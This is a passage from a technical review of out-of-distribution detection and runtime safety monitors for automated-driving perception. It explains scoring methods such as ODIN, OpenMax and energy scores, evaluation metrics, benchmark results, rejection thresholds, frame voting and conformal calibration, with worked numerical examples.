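
**Another sensor** can reveal an object that the camera network missed. One system in Ferreira and colleagues' survey compares the camera network's segmentation of the scene with the geometry of lidar points, and another uses a second camera to look for missed detections. The review *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) notes that lidar also works well in varying light. Lidar can confirm that something solid is ahead, but simple geometry may not show whether it is a person or a cardboard figure.

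### What remains visible in an end-to-end model

An end-to-end driving model turns camera images into a planned path and may not produce a list of pedestrians and vehicles. A monitor may then have no object crops, class scores or bounding-box sizes to check, but it can still use the images, the model's activations, the planned path and the other sensors. For example, it can check whether the path runs through something the lidar has detected.

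Some of these models, called vision-language-action (VLA) models, also write out their reasoning before they give a path. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) tests whether a monitor can use this text as a specification, with another model judging whether the path carries out the manoeuvre described. Four judges reached F1 scores of 0.56 to 0.62 when given only the path's raw coordinates. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of problems found). A curve in the road can look like a lane change in raw coordinates, and F1 rose to between 0.65 and 0.82 when the judges were also given the path's position relative to the lane.

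The check detects only disagreement between the text and the path, so it misses cases where both rest on the same misreading of the scene. The text may also be a poor record of what the camera captured. *Rethinking Language's Role in Efficient VLA for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns that training on language rewards matching common language patterns over factual observation. It adds that methods for detecting unfamiliar input at runtime exist, but current evaluations of driving VLA models do not include them.

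Of the remaining signals, activations seem to need the least computation. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) compares failure monitors for VLA models in simulation and reports that its own small probe had the lowest running time, 0.026 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, with competitive accuracy. Such a probe predicts whether a task will fail, so it is more an error monitor than a detector of unfamiliar input.

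### Scores from the class outputs

The simplest score is the **softmax baseline**. With class scores *v* and softmax probabilities *P*, it is

$$A(x) = 1 - \max_j P(y=j \mid x).$$

For class scores of 4, 1 and 0, the top softmax probability is 0.936, so the anomaly score is 1 − 0.936 = 0.064. The baseline needs no tuning or extra computation, but it has all the weaknesses of softmax.

**ODIN**, a method by Liang and colleagues, changes the baseline in two ways. It divides the class scores by a constant *T*, called the temperature, before applying softmax:

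$$S_T(x) = \max_j \frac{e^{v_j(x)/T}}{\sum_i e^{v_i(x)/T}}$$

It then shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that raises this value, and scores the altered image:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S_T(x)\big), \qquad A(x) = 1 - S_T(\tilde{x})$$

A high temperature keeps large scores distinguishable. Ordinary softmax gives nearly the same confidence for scores of 8, 2 and 0 (0.997) as for 16, 4 and 0 (more than 0.9999). When *T* is large, ODIN ranks images by how far the top score lies above the average score, which is 4.7 for the first set and 9.3 for the second. ODIN also shifts the pixels because this tends to change the confidence on familiar images more than on unfamiliar ones. The shift requires a backward pass through the network to find the direction and another forward pass to score the result, which may be too slow for a vehicle that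 runs its network many times a second.

**OpenMax** adds an explicit "unknown" class without training on unknown examples. The 2019 comparison by Henriksson and colleagues sets out the steps:

1. For each class, average the score vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly.
2. Measure how far those images lie from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution (a standard model for extreme values) to the largest distances.
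3. For a new image, use the fitted distributions to give each of the top few classes a weight ω between 0 and 1. The weight is low if the image lies unusually far from that class's average.
4. Multiply each class score by its weight, and give the amounts removed to the unknown class:

$$\hat{v}_j = \omega_j v_j, \qquad \hat{v}_{0} = \sum_j (1-\omega_j)\, v_j$$

5. Apply softmax to all the scores, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winning probability is too low.

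Suppose an image scores 4 for "pedestrian" and 1 and 0 for the other two classes. The image lies so far from the average pedestrian that the pedestrian weight is 0.3, while the other weights are 1. The pedestrian score falls to 1.2, and the 2.8 removed from it goes to the unknown class. Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 0.70 and "pedestrian" 0.14. Without the weights, softmax would have given "pedestrian" 0.94.

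The **energy score**, from Liu and colleagues, keeps the information about level that softmax discards:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_j e^{v_j(x)/T}$$

Higher energy means a less familiar input. With *T* = 1, the energies of the two images that both had a softmax confidence of 0.94 differ by 10. For the scores 4, 1 and 0, the exponentials add up to 54.60 + 2.72 + 1 = 58.32. The natural logarithm of 58.32 is 4.07, so the energy is −4.07. For the scores −6, −9 and −10, the exponentials add up to 0.002479 + 0.000123 + 0.000045 = 0.002647. The natural logarithm of 0.002647 is −5.93, so the energy is +5.93.

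Energy measures unfamiliarity correctly only if unfamiliar images produce low class scores. If a network gives them high scores instead, the energy falls and they look more familiar than real photographs.

### Distance, reconstruction and disagreement

Another family of scores compares the network's internal features with those of the training data. Let *h*(*x*) be the feature vector of an image, μ_c the average feature vector of class *c*, and Σ the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. The **Mahalanobis score** is the squared distance to the nearest class average, measured in units of that variation:

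$$A(x) = \min_c\, (h(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

For example, two uncorrelated features might have variances of 4 and 0.25, with the pedestrian average at (5, 2). An image at (8, 2) is 3 units from the average along the feature that varies more, so its score is 3²/4 = 2.25. An image at (5, 4) is 2 units away along the feature that hardly varies among pedestrians, so its score is 2²/0.25 = 16. The second image scores higher even though it is closer to the average by ordinary distance.

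The method treats each class as one bell-shaped cloud, with the same shape for every class. If pedestrians form two clouds, say people standing and people on skateboards, the average may lie in the empty space between them, where no training image lies at all. The **nearest-neighbour score** avoids this. It stores the training features and measures the distance from the new image to the *k*-th closest:

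$$A(x) = \lVert z(x) - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here *z* is the feature vector scaled to length one, and *z*₍ₖ₎ is the same vector for the *k*-th nearest training image. Searching the stored vectors takes time, and storing them takes memory, about 2 gigabytes for a million vectors of 512 four-byte numbers.

An **autoencoder** needs nothing from the monitored network. It is a separate network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds the image from the code. Engineers train it on familiar images and use the rebuilding error as the score. For an image with *n* pixel values *xᵢ*, rebuilt as *x̂ᵢ*, the error is

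$$A(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

An autoencoder trained on pedestrians will often reconstruct a kangaroo badly, but a smooth object such as a blank white panel is easy to reconstruct even if nothing like it was in the training set.

In an **ensemble**, several networks with different starting weights or training settings process the same image. If they give probability vectors *p*₁ to *p_M* with average *p̄*, a common measure of disagreement is

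$$A(x) = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

*H* is the entropy, which is high when a prediction is spread out. Suppose one network gives 95% to "pedestrian" and 5% to "cyclist", and another gives the reverse. Their average is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69. Each network alone has an entropy of 0.20, so the disagreement is the difference, 0.49. If both networks give 50–50, as they might for a blurred figure, the disagreement is zero. The score can therefore separate unfamiliar input from noisy input, at least in principle, which softmax confidence can't do. It requires one run per network. Monte-Carlo dropout, a popular and less demanding alternative, uses a single network and switches random units off in each of several runs, but it still multiplies the computation. Networks trained on the same data can also make the same mistake, which leaves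 the disagreement low.

### How researchers grade a score

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a score over all possible cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. If four familiar images score 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.5 and 0.9, the unfamiliar image scores higher in seven of the eight familiar-unfamiliar pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 50%.

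The false-rejection rate at 95% detection, which papers usually abbreviate to FPR95, describes the monitor at a single cut-off. The tester sets the cut-off so that the monitor rejects 95% of the unfamiliar images, then calculates the share of familiar images it also rejects. This share includes images the network got wrong, so it is slightly broader than false rejection in the strict sense, which covers only images the network got right.

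Some papers also use FPR95 for a different quantity. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats familiar input as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images the monitor accepts when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones. An FPR95 of 40% therefore means many missed anomalies under this definition, but many false rejections under the other. Readers can't compare two papers' figures without checking which definition each paper uses.

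### Three monitors on small photographs

Henriksson and colleagues' comparison is the natural one for safety-cage research to cite, because it grew out of the SMILE projects. Its scores are now of historical interest, but the instability it exposed is still a problem. They trained four networks on CIFAR-10: VGG16, DenseNet-121 and two versions of Wide ResNet. They then tested the softmax baseline, ODIN and OpenMax on the CIFAR-10 test photographs and 10,000 images from each of three outlier sets: Tiny ImageNet, which has small photographs of 200 classes; SVHN, which has house numbers; and random noise.

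The table gives percentages for two of the networks, in the order ODIN / OpenMax / baseline:

| Network | Outliers | AUROC | Familiar images rejected at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Tiny ImageNet | 87.4 / 84.8 / 86.7 | 55.8 / 67.1 / 57.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | House numbers | 97.2 / 93.2 / 95.3 | 10.4 / 12.0 / 12.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | Noise | 95.5 / 95.2 / 99.0 | 7.7 / 9.5 / 3.3 |
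| VGG16 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.5 / 83.5 / 84.9 | 61.0 / 72.3 / 59.7 |
| VGG16 | House numbers | 88.2 / 85.4 / 89.3 | 45.4 / 66.9 / 31.4 |
| VGG16 | Noise | 5.5 / 6.0 / 33.0 | 99.8 / 99.6 / 97.7 |

On Tiny ImageNet, even an AUROC of 87% meant rejecting more than half of the familiar images. With a camera that delivers 30 frames a second, such a monitor would reject about 17 ordinary frames every second. Part of the difficulty is artificial, because CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet share some classes, and no monitor could fully separate two sets of photographs that both include cats.

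ODIN's 5.5% for VGG16 on noise means that it rated noise as more familiar than a real photograph almost every time. Henriksson and colleagues explain that noise stimulated this network more strongly than the training images did. The energy score would probably have failed here for the same reason. Reversing the score would give 94.5% on noise but ruin the results on the other two outlier sets, and an engineer can't know in advance which kind of outlier will arrive.

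The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenMax, which its designers built to work at one cut-off, not over the full range. However, it may favour both OpenMax and ODIN, because the researchers searched for the settings with the best average AUROC on the outlier sets. A carmaker cannot tune a detector this way because it does not have the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

They also saved each network after every tenth pass through the training data and tested the monitors on each version. On Tiny ImageNet, more accurate networks generally had better monitors, but the trend was weaker on house numbers and absent on noise. Even when two networks' accuracy differed by less than a tenth of a percentage point, their monitors' AUROC could differ by as much as 10 points on Tiny ImageNet and 20 on house numbers. Poor tuning can't fully explain this, since the baseline also varied and has nothing to tune.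 VGG16's trouble with noise was worse in the later, more accurate versions and did not appear while its accuracy was between 85% and 92%. A carmaker's routine software update could therefore leave the network's accuracy unchanged but make the cage less effective.

The 2019 comparison also shows that two detectors with similar AUROC can perform very differently at a strict cut-off. When only 5% of familiar images could be rejected, one DenseNet with OpenMax detected none of the outliers, despite an AUROC of 86.0%. The baseline on the same network had an AUROC of 87.5% and detected 42% of them. An emergency brake would have to operate at roughly that cut-off or a stricter one, and AUROC gives that range no special weight.

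Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors*, had tested something closer to driving. They trained a variational autoencoder, which also estimates how probable an image is, on simulated pictures of a sunny highway. Its scores perfectly separated these pictures from the same scenes with added fog and from simulated city streets (AUROC of 100% in both cases). The city scores were closer to the highway scores than the fog scores were, a difference the AUROC doesn't reflect. Both sets of outliers differ from the training images across most of the frame, so the result doesn't show that the autoencoder would notice one strange object on a sunny highway.

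### Results from 2025 and 2026

Most published figures are still for classifiers. *GAFD-CC* (2025) combines internal features with class scores and reports an average AUROC of 89.9% and an FPR95 of 39.7% over six outlier sets, for networks trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. CADRef, the closest competing method it lists, has 89.2% and 40.7%. ImageNet is a harder task than CIFAR-10, so these figures can't be compared with those of Henriksson and colleagues to measure progress. They show that a false-positive rate of about 40% at the usual operating point was competitive in late 2025.

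Average scores also hide large differences between datasets. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports that several existing methods are strongly biased towards particular datasets, and that its own method is steadier on average but not the best on every dataset. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* describes an experiment by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues in which 20 detection methods performed clearly worse, in ways that were hard to predict, when the training labels contained errors.

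Driving images need a finer test because most of the frame is usually ordinary road. Pixel-wise methods give each pixel its own anomaly score. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) evaluates a pixel-wise method on five established test sets. Three contain objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, and two contain small obstacles on the road, such as boxes and debris. The method's training images are street scenes with objects pasted in from other photographs.

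If testers count pixels, a monitor can meet the 95% target and still miss an entire obstacle. Suppose a test contains a cow that covers 20,000 pixels and a brick that covers 500. A monitor that flags every pixel of the cow and none of the brick has found 97.6% of the unfamiliar pixels.

Tests for object detectors have had a related fault. *FindMeIfYouCan* argues that the usual measures show how well a monitor identifies wrong predictions, but do not count unknown objects that the detector ignored. If a detector overlooks every kangaroo, it draws no wrong boxes around them, so the missed kangaroos do not lower the monitor's score. The paper's benchmark removes objects that overlap in meaning with the known classes. It sorts the rest by how closely they resemble those classes, and counts separately how many the detector found, ignored or mistook for something known.

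Another approach uses **vision-language models**, which process images and text together. They are trained on far more varied material than any driving dataset contains, so their training data may include kangaroos even if the pedestrian detector's does not. *ALOOD* (2026) uses text representations from CLIP, a vision-language model trained on pairs of images and captions, to detect unknown objects in lidar data. It needs only CLIP's text encoder, so it avoids processing camera images with a second large model.

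In *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) prompted vision-language models to identify ODD conditions in images without task-specific training. Prompts that supplied definitions and had the model reason step by step gave the best results, while some other prompts lowered recall.

In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly and accurately Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason1, a model with 7 billion parameters, labelled scenes "normal" or "anomaly". Unoptimised, the model took about 25 seconds per frame on a high-end graphics card. Compressing its weights to the 4-bit NVFP4 format and using faster attention code reduced this to about half a second. In a separate comparison, a version with uncompressed 16-bit weights and the same faster code took 0.485 seconds, so the compression may have contributed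 little to the speed.

A car at 50 km/h covers about seven metres in half a second, so the method is too slow for last-moment emergency braking decisions. Runwal and colleagues intend it to monitor situations that develop over seconds, such as a strange object far ahead on the road.

Accuracy is the bigger worry. On still images of damaged roads, a version compressed to a different 4-bit format, NF4, had 83% precision and 47% recall, so most of its detections were correct but it missed more than half of the damage. On video, recall fell to 10.6%. The researchers treat this as a hard limit on using NF4.

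For contrast, they trained a conventional anomaly detector on the same kind of road images, and it achieved an AUROC of almost 100%. They do not believe this figure because the normal images and the damaged roads came from different collections, with different cameras and locations, so the detector could separate the two by the overall look of the pictures without recognising damage. Any near-perfect result should be treated with the same suspicion if the familiar and unfamiliar images come from different sources.

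*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) trains a small scoring function on a vision-language model's internal representations instead of relying on its written answers, and calibrates it with examples of safe and unsafe planned paths. In CARLA driving simulator scenarios that were new to the monitor, it flagged 89.6% of the unsafe paths with one model and 88.4% with another, compared with 4.6% and 39.1% for the models' written answers. Leaving out the learned score raised the false alarm rate by 43.8 and 54.5 percentage points at a similar detection rate.

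These are the strongest figures here for a vision-language monitor, but they come from simulation and concern unsafe paths, not unfamiliar images. The calibration method also assumes that the order of examples does not matter. The paper acknowledges that this is not true of successive video frames, so the method's usual statistical guarantee does not strictly hold.

### Limits in theory

A monitor can estimate how probable each image is and reject the improbable ones, but the estimate can be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick et al., 2019) reports that models trained on CIFAR-10 photographs assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers of SVHN than to CIFAR-10's own test photographs. A monitor built on that likelihood would reject the photographs before the house numbers.

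One reason is that the most probable single image may not resemble a typical image. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Suppose the training images were pure noise, with each value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 (mid-grey) and variance 1. The log-density of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values. That sum is about 3,072 for a typical noise image and zero for a uniform grey image. The grey image therefore has a log-density about 1,536 higher, although it would practically never occur in the training data. The density model in this example is exactly right, so a better model would not help.

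Images of house numbers are smoother and simpler than most photographs, which raises their likelihood, as it does for a uniform grey image. A monitor could reject unusually high likelihoods as well as unusually low ones. That would catch the grey image, but not an unfamiliar image whose likelihood is in the normal range. The variational autoencoder that worked perfectly on the simulated highway also used an estimate of likelihood, so the approach can succeed on particular data, but that doesn't guarantee it will detect other kinds of outlier.

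A more general limit applies to every score learned from familiar data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang and colleagues prove that if familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap, no learning method can approach the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data, however much familiar data it is given.

Suppose a monitor is trained on the same photographs of pedestrians for each of two cities. In the first city, every human shape at the kerb is a person. In the second, shops put out so many life-size cardboard figures that most such shapes are advertising. The best monitor would accept human shapes at the kerb in the first city and reject them in the second. But the learning method receives identical data for both cities, so it produces the same monitor, which must be wrong in one of them. More photographs of pedestrians wouldn't help, because the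 missing information is about the cardboard figures.

Fang and colleagues show that learning can fail even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, for instance when there are infinitely many possible inputs and the learner can choose only from a restricted set of rules. They also prove that detection is learnable under narrower assumptions about which distributions can occur. These proofs concern guarantees over whole classes of distributions, so they don't rule out a particular monitor working well on a particular road. In practice, they mean that an engineer has to justify an assumption about the unfamiliar input the car will meet, since it can't be derived from the training data.

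## Setting the threshold and combining frames over time

Engineers can derive the cut-off for a monitor's score from how serious each kind of mistake is, or choose it from measured error rates. They must then decide how many rejected frames it takes to reject an object.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a classifier's top class has probability *p* of being correct. Acting on a wrong output costs *Cₑ*, rejecting the output costs *Cᵣ*, and acting on a correct output costs nothing. The expected cost of accepting is (1 − *p*)*Cₑ*, so rejection is cheaper when

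$$(1-p)\,C_e > C_r, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{C_r}{C_e}.$$

Under Chow's rule, published in 1970, a loss of 100 for an error and 5 for a rejection gives a cut-off of 1 − 5/100 = 0.95 for *p*, the probability that the prediction is correct. At *p* = 0.97, accepting has an average loss of 3, which is less than the 5 for rejecting. At *p* = 0.90, accepting has an average loss of 10, so rejecting is better.

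*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a rejection cost that can vary between inputs. If a rejection makes the car slow down, its cost might be 5 on an empty road and 20 with a lorry close behind. With the lorry there, the cut-off would fall to 0.80.

The rule assigns the same penalty to a rejection whether or not the output was right. That is reasonable if the car has a fallback, such as slowing gently. But if the cage deletes a detected pedestrian and the car does not brake, the rejection is harmless if the detection was false but may kill someone if the pedestrian was real.

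Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, derive a cut-off for this second case. Let λ be the number of false alarms that engineers would accept to avoid one missed object. Keeping a box that is real with probability *p* costs 1 − *p* false alarms on average, and dropping it costs λ*p*, so the cage should keep the box when

$$p \ge \frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

If missing a pedestrian is as bad as 19 false alarms, the cut-off is 0.05. A detection with a probability of 0.5 would fail Chow's test at 0.95 but pass this cut-off. Engineers therefore can't set the cut-off until they know what the vehicle does after a rejection.

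### When the probabilities are wrong

Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exact, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. However, many errors in the probabilities do no harm, because the decision depends only on which side of the cut-off the value falls. With a cut-off of 0.95, for example, the decision is the same whether the true value is 0.96 or 0.99. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses this to avoid estimating the probabilities.

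On unfamiliar input, however, the confidence can easily be wrong by enough to fall on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose a network labels 100 unfamiliar objects with a confidence of 0.97 each and gets only 60 right. Chow's rule accepts all 100 at an expected cost of 300, but the 40 errors cost 4,000, whereas rejecting all 100 would have cost 500.

Henriksson and colleagues found errors of this kind in a 2019 study that mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with outliers from Tiny ImageNet. They plotted the share of wrong outputs among accepted images as they made the monitor stricter. Some errors remained even among the images with the highest softmax confidence, so no cut-off could have removed every error without rejecting every image.

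Recalibrating the probabilities helps only on data similar to the data used for recalibration. Taylor and colleagues trained a model to convert an object detector's outputs into the probability that each box is real. On ordinary driving images from the BDD100K dataset, the average calibration error was 0.11 percentage points. In fog images from another dataset, DAWN, 17% of the boxes given a probability near 9.1% were real. That probability is the cut-off for λ = 10, which counts a missed object as ten false alarms. On average, dropping one of these boxes is therefore as bad as 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 false alarms, while keeping it adds only 0.83. The probabilities were too low in the fog images, so the rule would delete real objects that it should have kept.

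The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) describes Chow's rule as inappropriate when the confidence scores are estimates. An alternative is to measure the error rates at every cut-off and choose the cut-off with the lowest total penalty, limiting how often the system may reject input if necessary. This also works for scores that are not probabilities, such as an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The measured rates apply only to the kinds of input in the test.

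### Rare inputs and false rejections

Good error rates can still produce mostly wrong rejections when unfamiliar input is rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that one frame in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and that the monitor rejects 95% of unfamiliar frames and 5% of familiar ones. For simplicity, count every rejected familiar frame as a false rejection. A million frames then contain 100 unfamiliar ones, of which the monitor catches 95. It also rejects 49,995 of the 999,900 familiar frames. The share of rejections that are right is

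$$\frac{95}{95 + 49{,}995} \approx 0.0019,$$

or about 0.2%. At ten frames a second, the car processes 36,000 frames an hour, and the monitor makes about 1,800 false rejections.

Cutting false rejections to 1% of familiar frames raises the share of rejections that are correct to only 0.9%. For half of all rejections to be correct, the monitor could reject no more than about one in 10,500 familiar frames.

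AUROC doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar input is. Henriksson and colleagues recommend adding precision-recall curves when one kind of input is much rarer than the other. However, precision depends on the mix of images in the test. The monitor in the example has a precision of 0.2%, but it would have a precision of 95% with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar frames.

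The effect of the 1,800 false rejections depends on what the system does after each one. If the cage only suppresses detections, a false rejection on an empty road has no effect, but if the car slows down after every rejection, it would slow down too often to be usable.

### Latching and voting

The cage can use several frames before it decides. Suppose an ordinary pedestrian is in view for 40 frames, or four seconds at ten frames a second, and the monitor falsely rejects 1% of frames. A latching rule, which SMIRK uses, keeps the rejection in force after a single rejected frame. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of at least one false rejection is

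$$1 - 0.99^{40} \approx 0.33.$$

The cage would suppress the detection at some point in a third of encounters with real pedestrians. The risk budget invented for the example brake allowed this in 2% of encounters. To stay within that limit, a latching cage could falsely reject only about one frame in 2,000.

A voting rule might instead require three rejections in any five successive frames. The chance that a given window of five contains at least three false rejections is

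$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.01^k\, 0.99^{5-k} \approx 0.00001,$$

or about once in 100,000 windows. A 40-frame encounter has 36 overlapping windows, so the rule would fire wrongly in at most about one encounter in 2,800.

Both figures assume independent frames, and video violates this assumption. If low sun or an unusual coat causes a false rejection, the next frame a tenth of a second later shows nearly the same image. At the extreme, the monitor gives the same verdict in all 40 frames:

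| Rule | Wrongly fires, independent frames | Wrongly fires, same verdict in every frame |
|---|---|---|
| Latch after one rejection | 33% of encounters | 1% of encounters |
| Three in five | At most 0.04% of encounters | 1% of encounters |

Errors in real video are partly correlated from frame to frame, so a calculation that assumes independence makes latching look worse than it is and voting look much better. Engineers therefore have to measure both on recorded sequences.

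Voting also takes time. At ten frames a second, the third rejection comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h covers 2.8 metres in that time. Waiting for the vote before braking therefore raises the distance covered before the brakes act from about 4.9 metres to 7.6, using the earlier allowance of 0.35 seconds for processing and brake response. If the car brakes without waiting, it may already be braking for a plastic bag when the cage rejects the detection. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) accordingly treats safe braking as a function of the distance to the obstacle, the robot's speed and the detector's threshold.

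Voting lowers the detection rate more when the monitor is weak. If the monitor rejects only half of the frames that show an unfamiliar object, and frames are again assumed to be independent, latching detects the object within five frames 97% of the time, while a three-in-five vote detects it 50% of the time.

Counting rejected frames also discards how strange each frame was. The CUSUM method (short for cumulative sum) keeps that information by adding up evidence over time:

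$$S_t = \max\!\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{q_1(a_t)}{q_0(a_t)}\right)$$

Here *aₜ* is the score at time *t*, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the probability densities of scores on familiar and unfamiliar input. The sum stays near zero on familiar input and climbs when the scores fit *q*₁ better, but *q*₁ is unknown for a new kind of object. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applied CUSUM to the errors of a model that predicts the paths of other road users. Its three variants had worst-case average delays of 3, 5 and 8 samples, and the variants given less information about the distributions were slower.

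Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, do not need *q*₁ because they use only familiar images. They convert each score to a p-value, the share of held-out familiar images that score at least as high. An alarm based on a single small p-value would be too sensitive, so they convert each of several p-values to a factor and multiply the factors. One simple choice of factor is 0.5/√*p*, which is 5 for a p-value of 0.01 and 0.71 for a p-value of 0.5. Three frames in a row with p-values of 0.01 raise the total from 1 to 125, while one such frame followed by five with p-values of 0.5 leaves it at 0.88.

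In a test on a simulated emergency braking system whose camera network misjudged distances in heavy rain, the approach detected the rain in less than a second, with very few false alarms. That is fast enough for a change in the weather, but a car at 50 km/h travels up to 14 metres in that time, which may be too far if an unfamiliar object appears suddenly.

### Conformal calibration

Cai and Koutsoukos's p-values come from conformal calibration, a way to set a cut-off with a statistical guarantee from a small sample. Because they calibrated on familiar images, the guarantee limits false rejections and does not cover missed anomalies. To limit missed anomalies, engineers have to calibrate on examples that the cage should reject. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, did this for a system that warns drivers when another vehicle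 is about to come too close. For an anomaly score, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose the tolerated miss rate ε, for example 5%.
2. Collect *N* separate examples that the cage should reject, and keep them out of the monitor's training.
3. Score the examples and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
4. Use the *k*-th highest score as the cut-off, where *k* is (*N* + 1)(1 − ε) rounded up. Reject any new input that scores at least as high.

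With 39 examples and ε = 5%, *k* is 38, so the cut-off is the second-lowest score. If a new example comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 40 ranks when all 40 scores are sorted together. The cage misses the new example only if its score is one of the lowest two, which has a probability of 2/40, or 5%. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the monitor.

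Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* that, with *N* examples, the smallest miss rate the method can guarantee without rejecting everything is 1/(*N* + 1). A 5% limit takes at least 19 examples, and a 1% limit takes at least 99. Guaranteeing the 95% detection requirement for the example brake would therefore take at least 19 unfamiliar objects that make the brake act wrongly.

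The guarantee needs only 19 examples because it is an average over all the calibration sets engineers might have collected. If the cut-off is the lowest of 19 scores, the true miss rate is above 10% with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about 14%. Engineers who want 95% confidence that their own cut-off misses at most 5% need 59 examples, with the cut-off at the lowest score, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Luo and colleagues' formula for conventional guarantees would give about 600, but it uses a general-purpose bound that is loose in this case.

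The guarantee does not limit false alarms. Luo and colleagues also calibrated a warning system for a robot that picks up objects. At ε = 5%, the system missed 5% of failed grasps and raised false alarms on 11% of successful ones. When they replaced its score with random numbers, misses stayed within the limit, but false alarms rose to between 90% and 95% of successful grasps. On nuScenes, a set of recorded drives in Boston and Singapore, their driver-warning system had a false-alarm rate well below 1% with only 50 to 70 unsafe examples for calibration.

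### Exchangeability and new kinds of object

The rank argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old examples and the new one is equally likely. Successive video frames aren't exchangeable, so 39 frames of one kangaroo can't replace 39 separate encounters. Luo and colleagues took one trajectory from each driving scene, but misses on different test examples can still be correlated. They argue that this correlation hardly matters to a driver who rarely meets danger, but it may matter to a company with a large fleet, many of whose warnings could fail together.

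Feldman and colleagues used a single moment from each failed quadcopter flight, when a human observer stopped it. Their guarantee therefore covers whole flights, although the monitor checks every moment. In one test, a simulated quadcopter steered by camera through a gate, and an observer stopped 45 of 200 flights that seemed likely to miss it. The researchers fitted the warning system to 30 failed and 100 successful flights, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 20 times with different selections of flights. The warning system's average miss rate stayed within the chosen limit for all four ways of encoding the images. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) uses the same kind of score in aircraft and shows a p-value to the pilot, who can watch the risk rise and abort the manoeuvre when it passes the limit.

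A new kind of object breaks exchangeability because it does not come from the same source as the calibration examples. Suppose engineers calibrate a cage on animals and fallen cargo, and then life-size cardboard figures appear on the streets. The figures may all score below the cut-off because they look like pedestrians, in which case the cage would miss every one. If they made up 10% of the objects it should reject, the overall miss rate could rise from 5% to 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* calls the assumption that design-time and run-time data share one distribution the "closed-world assumption", and it fails in SOTIF's unknown scenarios.

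Feldman and colleagues tested such a failure with simulated quadcopters that could hit pillars on either side of a room. They calibrated on 25 crashes with a miss limit of 5%. When at least a quarter of the calibration flights started on each side, the miss rate stayed near 5%, even if the proportions changed in the test flights. When all the calibration flights started on one side, the miss rate rose sharply as more test flights started on the other.

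Taylor and colleagues found a similar effect on real road images, although they calibrated a detector's confidence cut-off instead of an anomaly monitor. They required the detector to miss no more than 20% of the objects in an image on average. With a single cut-off for all the weather in DAWN, the detector missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and it exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate cut-offs for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

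Night driving was harder. On BDD100K, a cut-off calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating on night images brought the misses back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image, far too many for emergency braking. No cut-off could have reduced the misses much further, because the detector failed to find 11% to 18% of the objects even at its lowest confidence setting. The method also requires knowing the current conditions, and the study's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

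## Deciding what the perception system reports when it does not recognise something

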